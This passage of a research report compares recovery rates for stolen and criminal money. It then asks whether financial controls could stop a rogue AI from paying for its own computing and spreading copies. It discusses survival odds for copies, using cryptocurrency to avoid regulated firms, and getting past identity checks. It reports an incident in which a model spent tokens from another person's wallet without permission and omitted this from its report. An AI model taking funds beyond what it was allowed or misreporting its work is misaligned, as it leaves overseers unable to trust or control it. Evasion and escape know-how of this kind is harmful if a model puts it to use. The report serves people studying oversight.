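On these figures, OECD countries froze 1% to 2% of what officials stole and returned 0.2% to 0.3%. Fourteen members did not answer the later survey, but Gray and colleagues doubted that the missing answers would have changed the results much.

*Uneven Recovery* (Brimbeuf 2025) reports that StAR's public database of cross-border corruption cases documented more than $10 billion in returns between 1997 and 2023. If officials stole $20 billion to $40 billion a year over those 27 years, the authorities returned 0.9% to 1.9% of the total.

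Later totals are larger, but they mix money at different stages of recovery, and some of it may never be returned. StAR's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives $16.5 billion for money that authorities had frozen, confiscated or returned. *Project background*, by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption groups, now gives $17 billion.

The recovery rate for corruption is therefore about the same as Europol's 1.1% for organised crime, though both estimates are too rough to compare closely. Knowing who stole the money seems to help surprisingly little in recovering it.

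### Why frozen money may never go back

An investigator in Zurich or London has to connect the money to a crime, but the best evidence is usually in the country the money came from. It may include contracts, ministry payment records and witnesses. States obtain such evidence through mutual legal assistance, a system of formal requests between governments' authorities. A ruler who is still in power can make sure that nobody sends or answers a request. International law also protects a serving head of state from prosecution in foreign courts, though it doesn't protect every relative or business partner.

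Prosecutors cannot always find the evidence they need, even after a ruler loses power. Switzerland froze Egyptian assets when President Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011. Gray and colleagues valued the assets at $474 million. In April 2022 Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation without charging anyone and released about 400 million francs because they could not show that the money came from crime.

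Even successful cases are slow. The StAR database has start and end dates for only about 15% of its cases, and Brimbeuf warns that some of those dates look wrong. Excluding entries with a duration of zero, the average case took 7.1 years. On average, it took 4.5 years to get from freezing to confiscation and another 2.8 from confiscation to return. Cases can take years longer when there are appeals or when the money has passed through several countries, and one case involved nine countries.

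Settlements accounted for 74% of the money that OECD countries returned between 2010 and mid-2012, while criminal confiscation accounted for only 13%. British agencies also use settlements to save time. Direct contact between investigators helps too. StAR arranged more than 80 meetings on such cases in 2024, and the contacts it arranged between Nigeria and the United States led to an agreement to return $53 million.

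After confiscation, two governments may still disagree about who should have the money. The UN Convention against Corruption requires states to return embezzled public funds, but a country whose officials took bribes has a weaker claim, because the money came from a company rather than the state. *The Progressive Development of International Law on the Return of Stolen Assets* notes that negotiators drafted the treaty's article on returns before states had much experience of them. When the telecoms company VimpelCom settled a case over bribes to Uzbek officials in 2016, $397.5 million stayed in the Dutch treasury because Dutch law had no procedure for sending it to Uzbekistan. This outcome is fairly typical, according to figures in UNODC's *More settlements reached in foreign bribery cases* (2013). Settlements in 395 foreign bribery cases brought in $5.8 billion, of which only $197 million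 went, or was due to go, to the countries whose officials had allegedly taken the bribes.

A government that wants to return the money may worry that the same people will steal it again. Switzerland and Angola dealt with this by agreeing in advance how to spend $64 million. The money paid for projects such as clearing landmines, building hospitals and supplying water, and the two governments managed the spending together.

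### Marcos, Abacha, 1MDB and Gaddafi

The best-known recoveries are much better than average. Ferdinand Marcos ruled the Philippines until 1986, and Sani Abacha ruled Nigeria from 1993 until he died in 1998. The US Justice Department says officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. The table compares these cases with Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. The estimates for Marcos and Abacha come from Transparency International's 2004 list.

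| Case | Estimated theft | Returned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcos | $5bn–$10bn | $683m from Switzerland | 7%–14% |
| Abacha | $2bn–$5bn | About $1.3bn from Switzerland, the United States and Jersey | 26%–65% |
| 1MDB | $4.5bn | About $1.4bn with American help | 31% |
| Gaddafi | More than $27bn | $16m from Britain by mid-2012 | Less than 0.1% |

The shares depend heavily on what each row includes. The Swiss money from the Marcos case reached the Philippines in August 2003, 17 years after Marcos fell, and almost half of it was interest. The original deposits were about $356 million, or 4% to 7% of the estimated theft. That share excludes the Marcos property that the Philippines has recovered at home and in other countries.

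According to the foreword to Reuter's book, Nigeria's campaign in the early 2000s to recover stolen money took thousands of hours of investigation and cost millions of dollars in legal fees, and the country got back "just a portion" of the money.

In the 1MDB case, the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which had helped the fund borrow, also agreed to pay Malaysia $2.5 billion in cash. Counting that payment would raise the recovery rate from 31% to 87%, but the bank paid with its own money, so the payment took nothing from the thieves.

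The Libyan estimate comes from elEconomista's *Seizure of assets from graft up but little money returned*. Britain returned the $16 million after Libya brought a civil case, but mid-2012 was less than a year after Gaddafi's death, so the final share should be higher. Libya could look like a success if the estimate included assets frozen under UN sanctions. Four OECD countries alone froze $25.6 billion, almost as much as Gaddafi's regime is supposed to have taken. Gray and colleagues left that money out because the sanctions covered state bodies such as Libya's central bank, and nobody could tell how much of it was stolen.

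Estimates of the amount stolen may also be too high. Gray and colleagues found that news reports typically give far larger sums than investigators can trace. A new government has a reason to quote a high figure for what its predecessor stole.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember Marcos and Abacha partly because so much money came back, so their cases are weak evidence of how much is recovered from corrupt rulers in general. The StAR database is broader, but it has a similar bias because it includes only thefts that led to a case. Authorities returned money in 212 of its 556 cases, or 38%. If 100 rulers stole money, investigators opened cases against ten of them, and four of those cases ended in a return, then the database would show a success rate of 40%, although only 4% of the rulers lost any money.

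Countries also choose whether to report their cases. Half of the countries in the UN convention, including Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, have never answered StAR's questionnaires, according to *What global data tells us about asset recovery* (Brimbeuf, 2026). StAR adds cases from public sources, which are more likely to cover a large return than an investigation that quietly ended. Brimbeuf concludes that the database probably overrepresents successes.

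StAR's counting method can exaggerate success further because it lists related actions in different countries as separate entries. About 230 entries, two-fifths of the total, belong to one of 59 groups of related cases. A single well-run campaign, such as Nigeria's pursuit of the Abacha money, can therefore count as several successes.

### Changes of government and reports from banks

The Philippines, Nigeria and Malaysia began to get the money back only after Marcos had fled, Abacha had died and Prime Minister Najib Razak had lost an election. This suggests that recovery depends more on who is in power than on whether banks notice anything suspicious.

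The freezes after the Arab uprisings of 2011 support that explanation. Money from Egypt and Tunisia made up 39% of the value that OECD countries froze between 2010 and mid-2012, or 55% excluding freezes where the country of origin is secret. Canada, Switzerland and the EU froze it by decree or special legislation, without waiting for a request. Much of the money had presumably been in their banks for years. Customer checks may still have helped the banks find the accounts once governments had named the owners.

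The database rarely lists a bank's report as the event that started a recovery. A request for legal assistance helped start 35% of cases, and an investigation in the country holding the money helped start 19%. A financial intelligence unit suspended a suspicious transaction in only 3%, always alongside one of the other two. These figures probably understate what banks contributed, because the database doesn't give the starting event for 42% of cases, and a bank's report could have prompted some of the investigations.

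The returns of 2010 to mid-2012 fit the explanation less well than the freezes do. Kazakhstan received $56.6 million and Tanzania $45.8 million, together 70% of the total, and neither country had overthrown its rulers. Both sums came from settlements, and Tanzania's came from BAE Systems, a British arms company accused of bribery. Rulers may be happy to accept money from a foreign company when the case doesn't threaten them.

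Foreign prosecutors can also act against people who are still in power. The United States sued to recover 1MDB assets in 2016, two years before Najib lost office. It also sought property belonging to Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, and a 2014 settlement required him to sell about $30 million of it. But the family still ran the country, so there was no trustworthy government to receive the proceeds. In 2021 the Justice Department announced that $26.6 million would pay for vaccines and medicines there, supplied through the UN and a charity.

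Brimbeuf found that money was less likely to go back to autocracies than to more democratic countries. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because the analysis classifies successful cases by the type of government at the time of the return. If a dictator falls, a democracy replaces him and Switzerland then sends the money back, the case counts as a return to a democracy. Such cases fit the explanation, but democracies may also recover more because they have better courts and more independent investigators. Brimbeuf cites research by Heathershaw and colleagues, who found that some financial centres were more willing to prosecute exiled former officials than those still in power.

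A change of government seems to make recovery much more likely, mainly because the new rulers will ask for the money and supply evidence. Egypt and Libya show that a change of government alone is not enough. A more reliable test would start with a list of suspected rulers drawn up before anyone knew which of them would fall, then compare recoveries from those who lost power with recoveries from those who stayed.

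### What Britain has frozen and confiscated

The Home Office says the UK Action Against Corruption Programme, which funds work meant to discourage corrupt officials from laundering money in Britain, led to confiscations of £286.8 million between 2015 and March 2025. At that average rate, it would take about 20 years to confiscate the £590.3 million in suspected grand corruption money that Taylor counts as frozen in 2025/26.

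The programme's total rose by only £27.4 million in the three years to March 2024, then by £46.2 million in the following year. Political change abroad may make the total rise faster again. With StAR's support, the new government of Bangladesh set up a task force on stolen assets under the governor of its central bank. That government had asked for help before the London freezes described earlier.

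Britain has less experience of sharing recovered money with other countries. The Home Office reports that £8.0 million was recovered in 2025/26 in cases where Britain and another country divided the assets. This was the highest figure in six years, but it covers all kinds of crime and includes Britain's share.

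## What the figures imply for an AI acting outside the law

Authorities recover roughly 1% of what organised criminals in the EU earn, and perhaps 1% or 2% of what corrupt officials steal. Financial controls would probably do little to hinder an AI that could do what these people do. It would likely keep about 99% of its money, which it could use to pay for the computers it runs on.

This argument treats the interception rate as an offender's chance of losing the money. It also assumes that an AI could earn and move money much as criminals do, and that financial controls work mainly by seizing money.

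### Who thinks an AI could pay its own way

Researchers were testing AI agents for this ability by 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI's ability to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, use it to buy more computing power, and install copies of itself on new machines. The definition does not require the AI to escape from its developer, because someone might leak or steal it.

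*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI could soon support itself without human involvement. It bases this on existing technology, not on interception rates. In particular, whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls its money, and the wallet need not be tied to a verified person. *The Agent Economy* (2026) treats such independence as a goal, because agents without their own money have to rely on human sponsors.

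A commentary in the Indian newspaper Business Standard comes closer to the argument from crime, predicting that a general AI could launder money in ways too complex for the police to follow easily. Articles about AI and financial crime also cite low interception rates. SUFE's *How AI could help fight financial crime by reinventing integrity*, for example, repeats the 2% figure for the EU.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, are also worried about AI agents that nobody can shut down. But they cite tests by Black and colleagues in which models completed many of the separate steps but could not put them all together, and had particular difficulty with identity checks. These researchers are asking whether an AI can get past the checks, and figures on how much money governments seize from human offenders are not enough to answer that.

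### A share of money is not a chance of losing it

Suppose 100 offenders each make $10,000. The interception rate is 1% whether the authorities take $100 from every offender or take everything from one and nothing from the rest. An AI that needed its money to keep running could easily survive losing $100, but it might have to shut down if it were the one that lost everything.

Even a small risk of losing everything adds up if it recurs every year:

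chance of keeping the money = (1 − yearly risk) multiplied by itself once for each year

| Yearly risk of losing everything | Chance of keeping it for 1 year | For 5 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 6.7% | 93% | 71% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

The 6.7% is Levi and Reuter's rough estimate of an American launderer's yearly risk of conviction. Conviction isn't the same as losing all the money, but the figure shows that an individual's risk can be several times the share of money that authorities take. The 30% is roughly cocaine sellers' risk of prison in the late 1980s.

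An average rate also hides differences between kinds of money. Imagine a country where offenders make $95 million in cash and $5 million through online accounts. If the authorities take 0.5% of the cash and 10.5% of the online money, they take $1 million, or 1% of the total. Someone who knew only the 1% would badly underestimate the risk to the online money.

Losing everything might not stop an AI that had copies elsewhere. Qu and colleagues point out that a group of copies can persist as long as it starts new ones faster than existing ones are shut down. If the risk of losing everything is 30% a year, one copy has a 17% chance of lasting five years. With ten copies, the chance that at least one lasts five years is 84%, if each has its own money and their risks are independent.

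The ten copies probably wouldn't be independent. Allen and colleagues note that even different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and copies of one model should be even more alike. If whatever gave away one copy gave away all ten, the chance would fall back to 17%.

No one has a record of AIs that tried to fund their own operation and how long they kept running, so none of these percentages is an estimate for a real AI.

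### Digital money and the need for computing

Much criminal income is cash that offenders soon spend near home, which leaves little for a bank to notice. The IMF's *Fighting Tech-Fueled Crime* (2025) reports that launderers still rely on banks and informal money changers as well as newer technology. An AI could hardly use cash without human help, so it would hold digital money, and most digital payments leave a record.

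Investigators can use such records to trace money through many wallets. In one fraud case the IMF describes, American investigators tracked thousands of crypto wallets that fraudsters had used to cheat more than 400 victims. Seizing the money is harder, because the authorities need either the key to the wallet or the cooperation of a firm that holds the coins. The British bitcoin case came to light when someone tried to buy houses with the proceeds, a purchase an AI would not need to make.

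An AI acting outside the law needs computing power and has to keep paying for it. The sellers are usually firms with premises, staff and bank accounts, so the authorities can find them and order them to cut off a customer. Qu and colleagues call dependence on one host or one identity-checked account a "choke point". Shutting down the host can disable the AI, however much money it has.

Some sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency, which weakens this control. Since 2013, US guidance has treated businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but has exempted people who only spend their own. Allen and colleagues explain that the rules therefore apply mostly where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An AI that earned and spent only cryptocurrency might never deal with a regulated firm. The seller would have to convert some of its takings to pay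 wages and electricity bills, but the exchange would check the seller's identity rather than the AI's.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI payments, notes that customer checks and other AML rules assume a human account holder, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent acts on its own. If an AI did apply for an ordinary account, a cautious bank would refuse it unless the account had an identifiable owner. But a human criminal could exploit the same uncertainty by putting a chain of agents between the money and its real owner.

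### Prison deters people, not software

No court can imprison an AI. In the earlier example of a $100,000 crime, the offender expects to lose $50,900 to prison, the laundering fee and confiscation. The threat of prison accounts for $40,000 of that, or nearly four-fifths. If AML rules reduce crime mainly by helping to put people in prison, most of that effect would not carry over to an AI.

The authorities could instead threaten to delete the AI. That might deter an AI with a long task to finish, since deletion would end the task early, but it would not deter an AI that behaved the same way whatever the risk.

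An AI also doesn't need to support a family or buy cars. Prichard's model of British organised crime implies that about 39% of offenders' revenue goes to personal spending. An AI could use that money to run more copies of itself or earn more.

Speed could help an AI too, though not everywhere. When a British bank asks for consent to a suspicious payment, the National Crime Agency takes 2.8 days on average to reply. An AI could do a lot elsewhere in that time, but the bank would still be holding the payment. On a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, there is normally no operator who can reverse a transfer. Allen and colleagues suggest building in spending limits and automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its payments look abnormal. An agent could still do harm on any system without them.

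Human helpers would restore some of the deterrence. If an AI needed a person to sign a contract or hold an account, that person could go to prison, and lawyers and bankers could also lose their careers. A helper might also keep the money, since an AI without legal standing could not sue to get it back. But some helpers would not know they were working for an AI, and the threat of punishment does little to deter people who think their work is lawful.

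Past interception rates may soon be a poor guide even to human crime. Australia's financial intelligence agency warned in May that criminals were using AI to invent identities, forge documents and disguise scam proceeds faster, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Watchdog Says Money Launderers Ramping Up AI for Scams* (2026). Banks are also getting new tools. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that would do compliance work for online financial firms.

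### Refusals that seizure figures omit

Suppose 100 AIs apply for bank accounts and the banks turn away 95. The other five make $10,000 each, and the authorities later seize $500 of the $50,000. The interception rate is 1%, even though the banks turned away 95% of the applicants.

This omission matters because refusing customers is a large part of what the rules require. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the compliance burden comes from identifying, screening and monitoring customers.

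An AI that failed to open an account at one bank could try another. If each application had a 5% chance of success and the results were independent, 20 applications would give it a 64% chance of opening at least one account. But each attempt would also give a bank another chance to notice and report a pattern, so the results might not stay independent.

Banks increasingly make these decisions without meeting the customer. In Hong Kong, people opened 74% of new accounts remotely in the last quarter of 2025, according to the territory's banking regulator (HKMA, 2026). Remote opening removes the most obvious obstacle for an AI applicant, which is having to appear in person. The regulator also warns that existing ways of verifying identity could become less effective.

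Companies not covered by AML rules also refuse AI customers. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a post on the blog samiopenlife, is written in the voice of an AI agent and describes its attempt to earn a living online. Within 40 days, all five of its ways of making money had stopped working. One publishing platform suspended its account without giving a reason, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. After 79 days, the agent had earned $50 and spent $2,370 on running costs, at $30 a day.

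This is a single anecdote about an agent that was apparently trying to earn money lawfully, and lack of demand hurt it at least as much as suspensions did. Still, the account suspension cut off a source of income, and it would never appear in any statistic on criminal money.

### What tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports results from RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. These include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the customer checks required by financial services. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

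The best models did well at getting money and computing, but less well at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. This is a problem for anyone relying on financial checks to stop an AI at the start. But the tasks were simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. The results are more than a year old, and models have improved so much since that the Institute's view of how they would do in real conditions may be out of date.

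As evidence that AI agents can't earn enough, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tested agents on complete freelance projects such as animation and architectural design. One of the best agents produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. In a more successful case, an agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Neither result shows how much a current model could earn over a year, after its costs.

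Other tests cover only whether an agent spends money sensibly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents small budgets and simulated sellers. It involved no real banks that could refuse the agents, so a good score is no evidence that an agent could get past identity checks.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was testing a trading app and needed some almost worthless tokens to pay fees on a test network. Nobody had given it any tokens or permission to spend them. After failing to get free ones, it used somebody else's real wallet and left this out of its final report. The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission, then decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value.

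OpenAI found out 91 days later, when it audited earlier runs. The incident is evidence that a model may take funds nobody gave it to finish a task. It is weak evidence about financial controls, because a bank would have had no reason to monitor tokens worth almost nothing. The audit relied on logs that OpenAI kept because the model ran on its own systems. If an AI ran on rented machines under a false name, its developer might have no logs to read.

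### How much money an AI would need

Qu and colleagues count an AI as self-funding when its expected revenue covers its running costs. These include the model itself, servers, outside tools, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Confiscation and laundering fees can be added to the same calculation:

revenue needed = running costs ÷ share of revenue the AI keeps

If the authorities take 1% on average, the AI needs $1.01 of revenue to cover each dollar of costs. If it also pays a 10% laundering fee, it needs $1.12. Losses of this size would matter only to an AI that was barely covering its costs.

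The cost of computing varies much more. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. A bigger model could cost far more, so the last row of the table assumes $100 an hour.

| Running cost | One copy for a year | 1,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 an hour (Qu and colleagues) | $8,760 | $8.8m |
| $30 a day (samiopenlife) | $10,950 | $11m |
| $100 an hour (assumed) | $876,000 | $876m |

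Many criminals make enough to pay for at least one copy. The retail drug dealers in Washington mentioned earlier averaged $28,000 in 1988, enough to run three copies for a year at $1 an hour each. The Dutch smuggler who could make €1.2 million from one cocaine shipment could have run the larger model assumed here for more than a year with that money.

Total criminal income is far larger. *The Money Laundering Surge* (Corwell, 2026) estimates that criminals laundered $158 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure. Even 1,000 copies of the expensive model would cost less than 0.6% of that. Offenders evidently keep sums as large as an AI would need.

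But the $158 billion is spread across a large number of people, many with established suppliers and contacts, and an AI would have to earn its share. In lawful work, it would compete with companies that could run equally good or better models on cheaper computing. It would face fewer such companies in crime, but it would still compete with human criminals who also have AI.

### Small operations and large ones

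A small AI operation would have a good chance of surviving the financial controls. At $1 an hour, it needs about $24 a day, far too little to stand out by its size. It would need only one seller willing to take its money, and it could spend each day's income before anyone froze it. Better models will probably find this easier. Gruetzemacher (2026) adds that researchers have worked extensively on preventing a loss of control over AI, but very little on what to do after it happens.

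The controls look stronger against an AI that tries to grow. Running 1,000 copies at $100 an hour each would cost $2.4 million a day in computing. Few sellers could supply that much, and they would have good reason to ask who the customer was. More copies would also mean more accounts and payments, any of which could lead investigators to the rest. A government could also require sellers of computing to identify their customers, as banks must.

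The authorities would also have an advantage over an AI with no lawful owner, because it could not instruct a lawyer or explain to a judge where its money came from, whereas rich human suspects can afford to fight a case for years. If a bank had already frozen the AI's account, the case might resemble that of the unclaimed money in suspended Barclays accounts.
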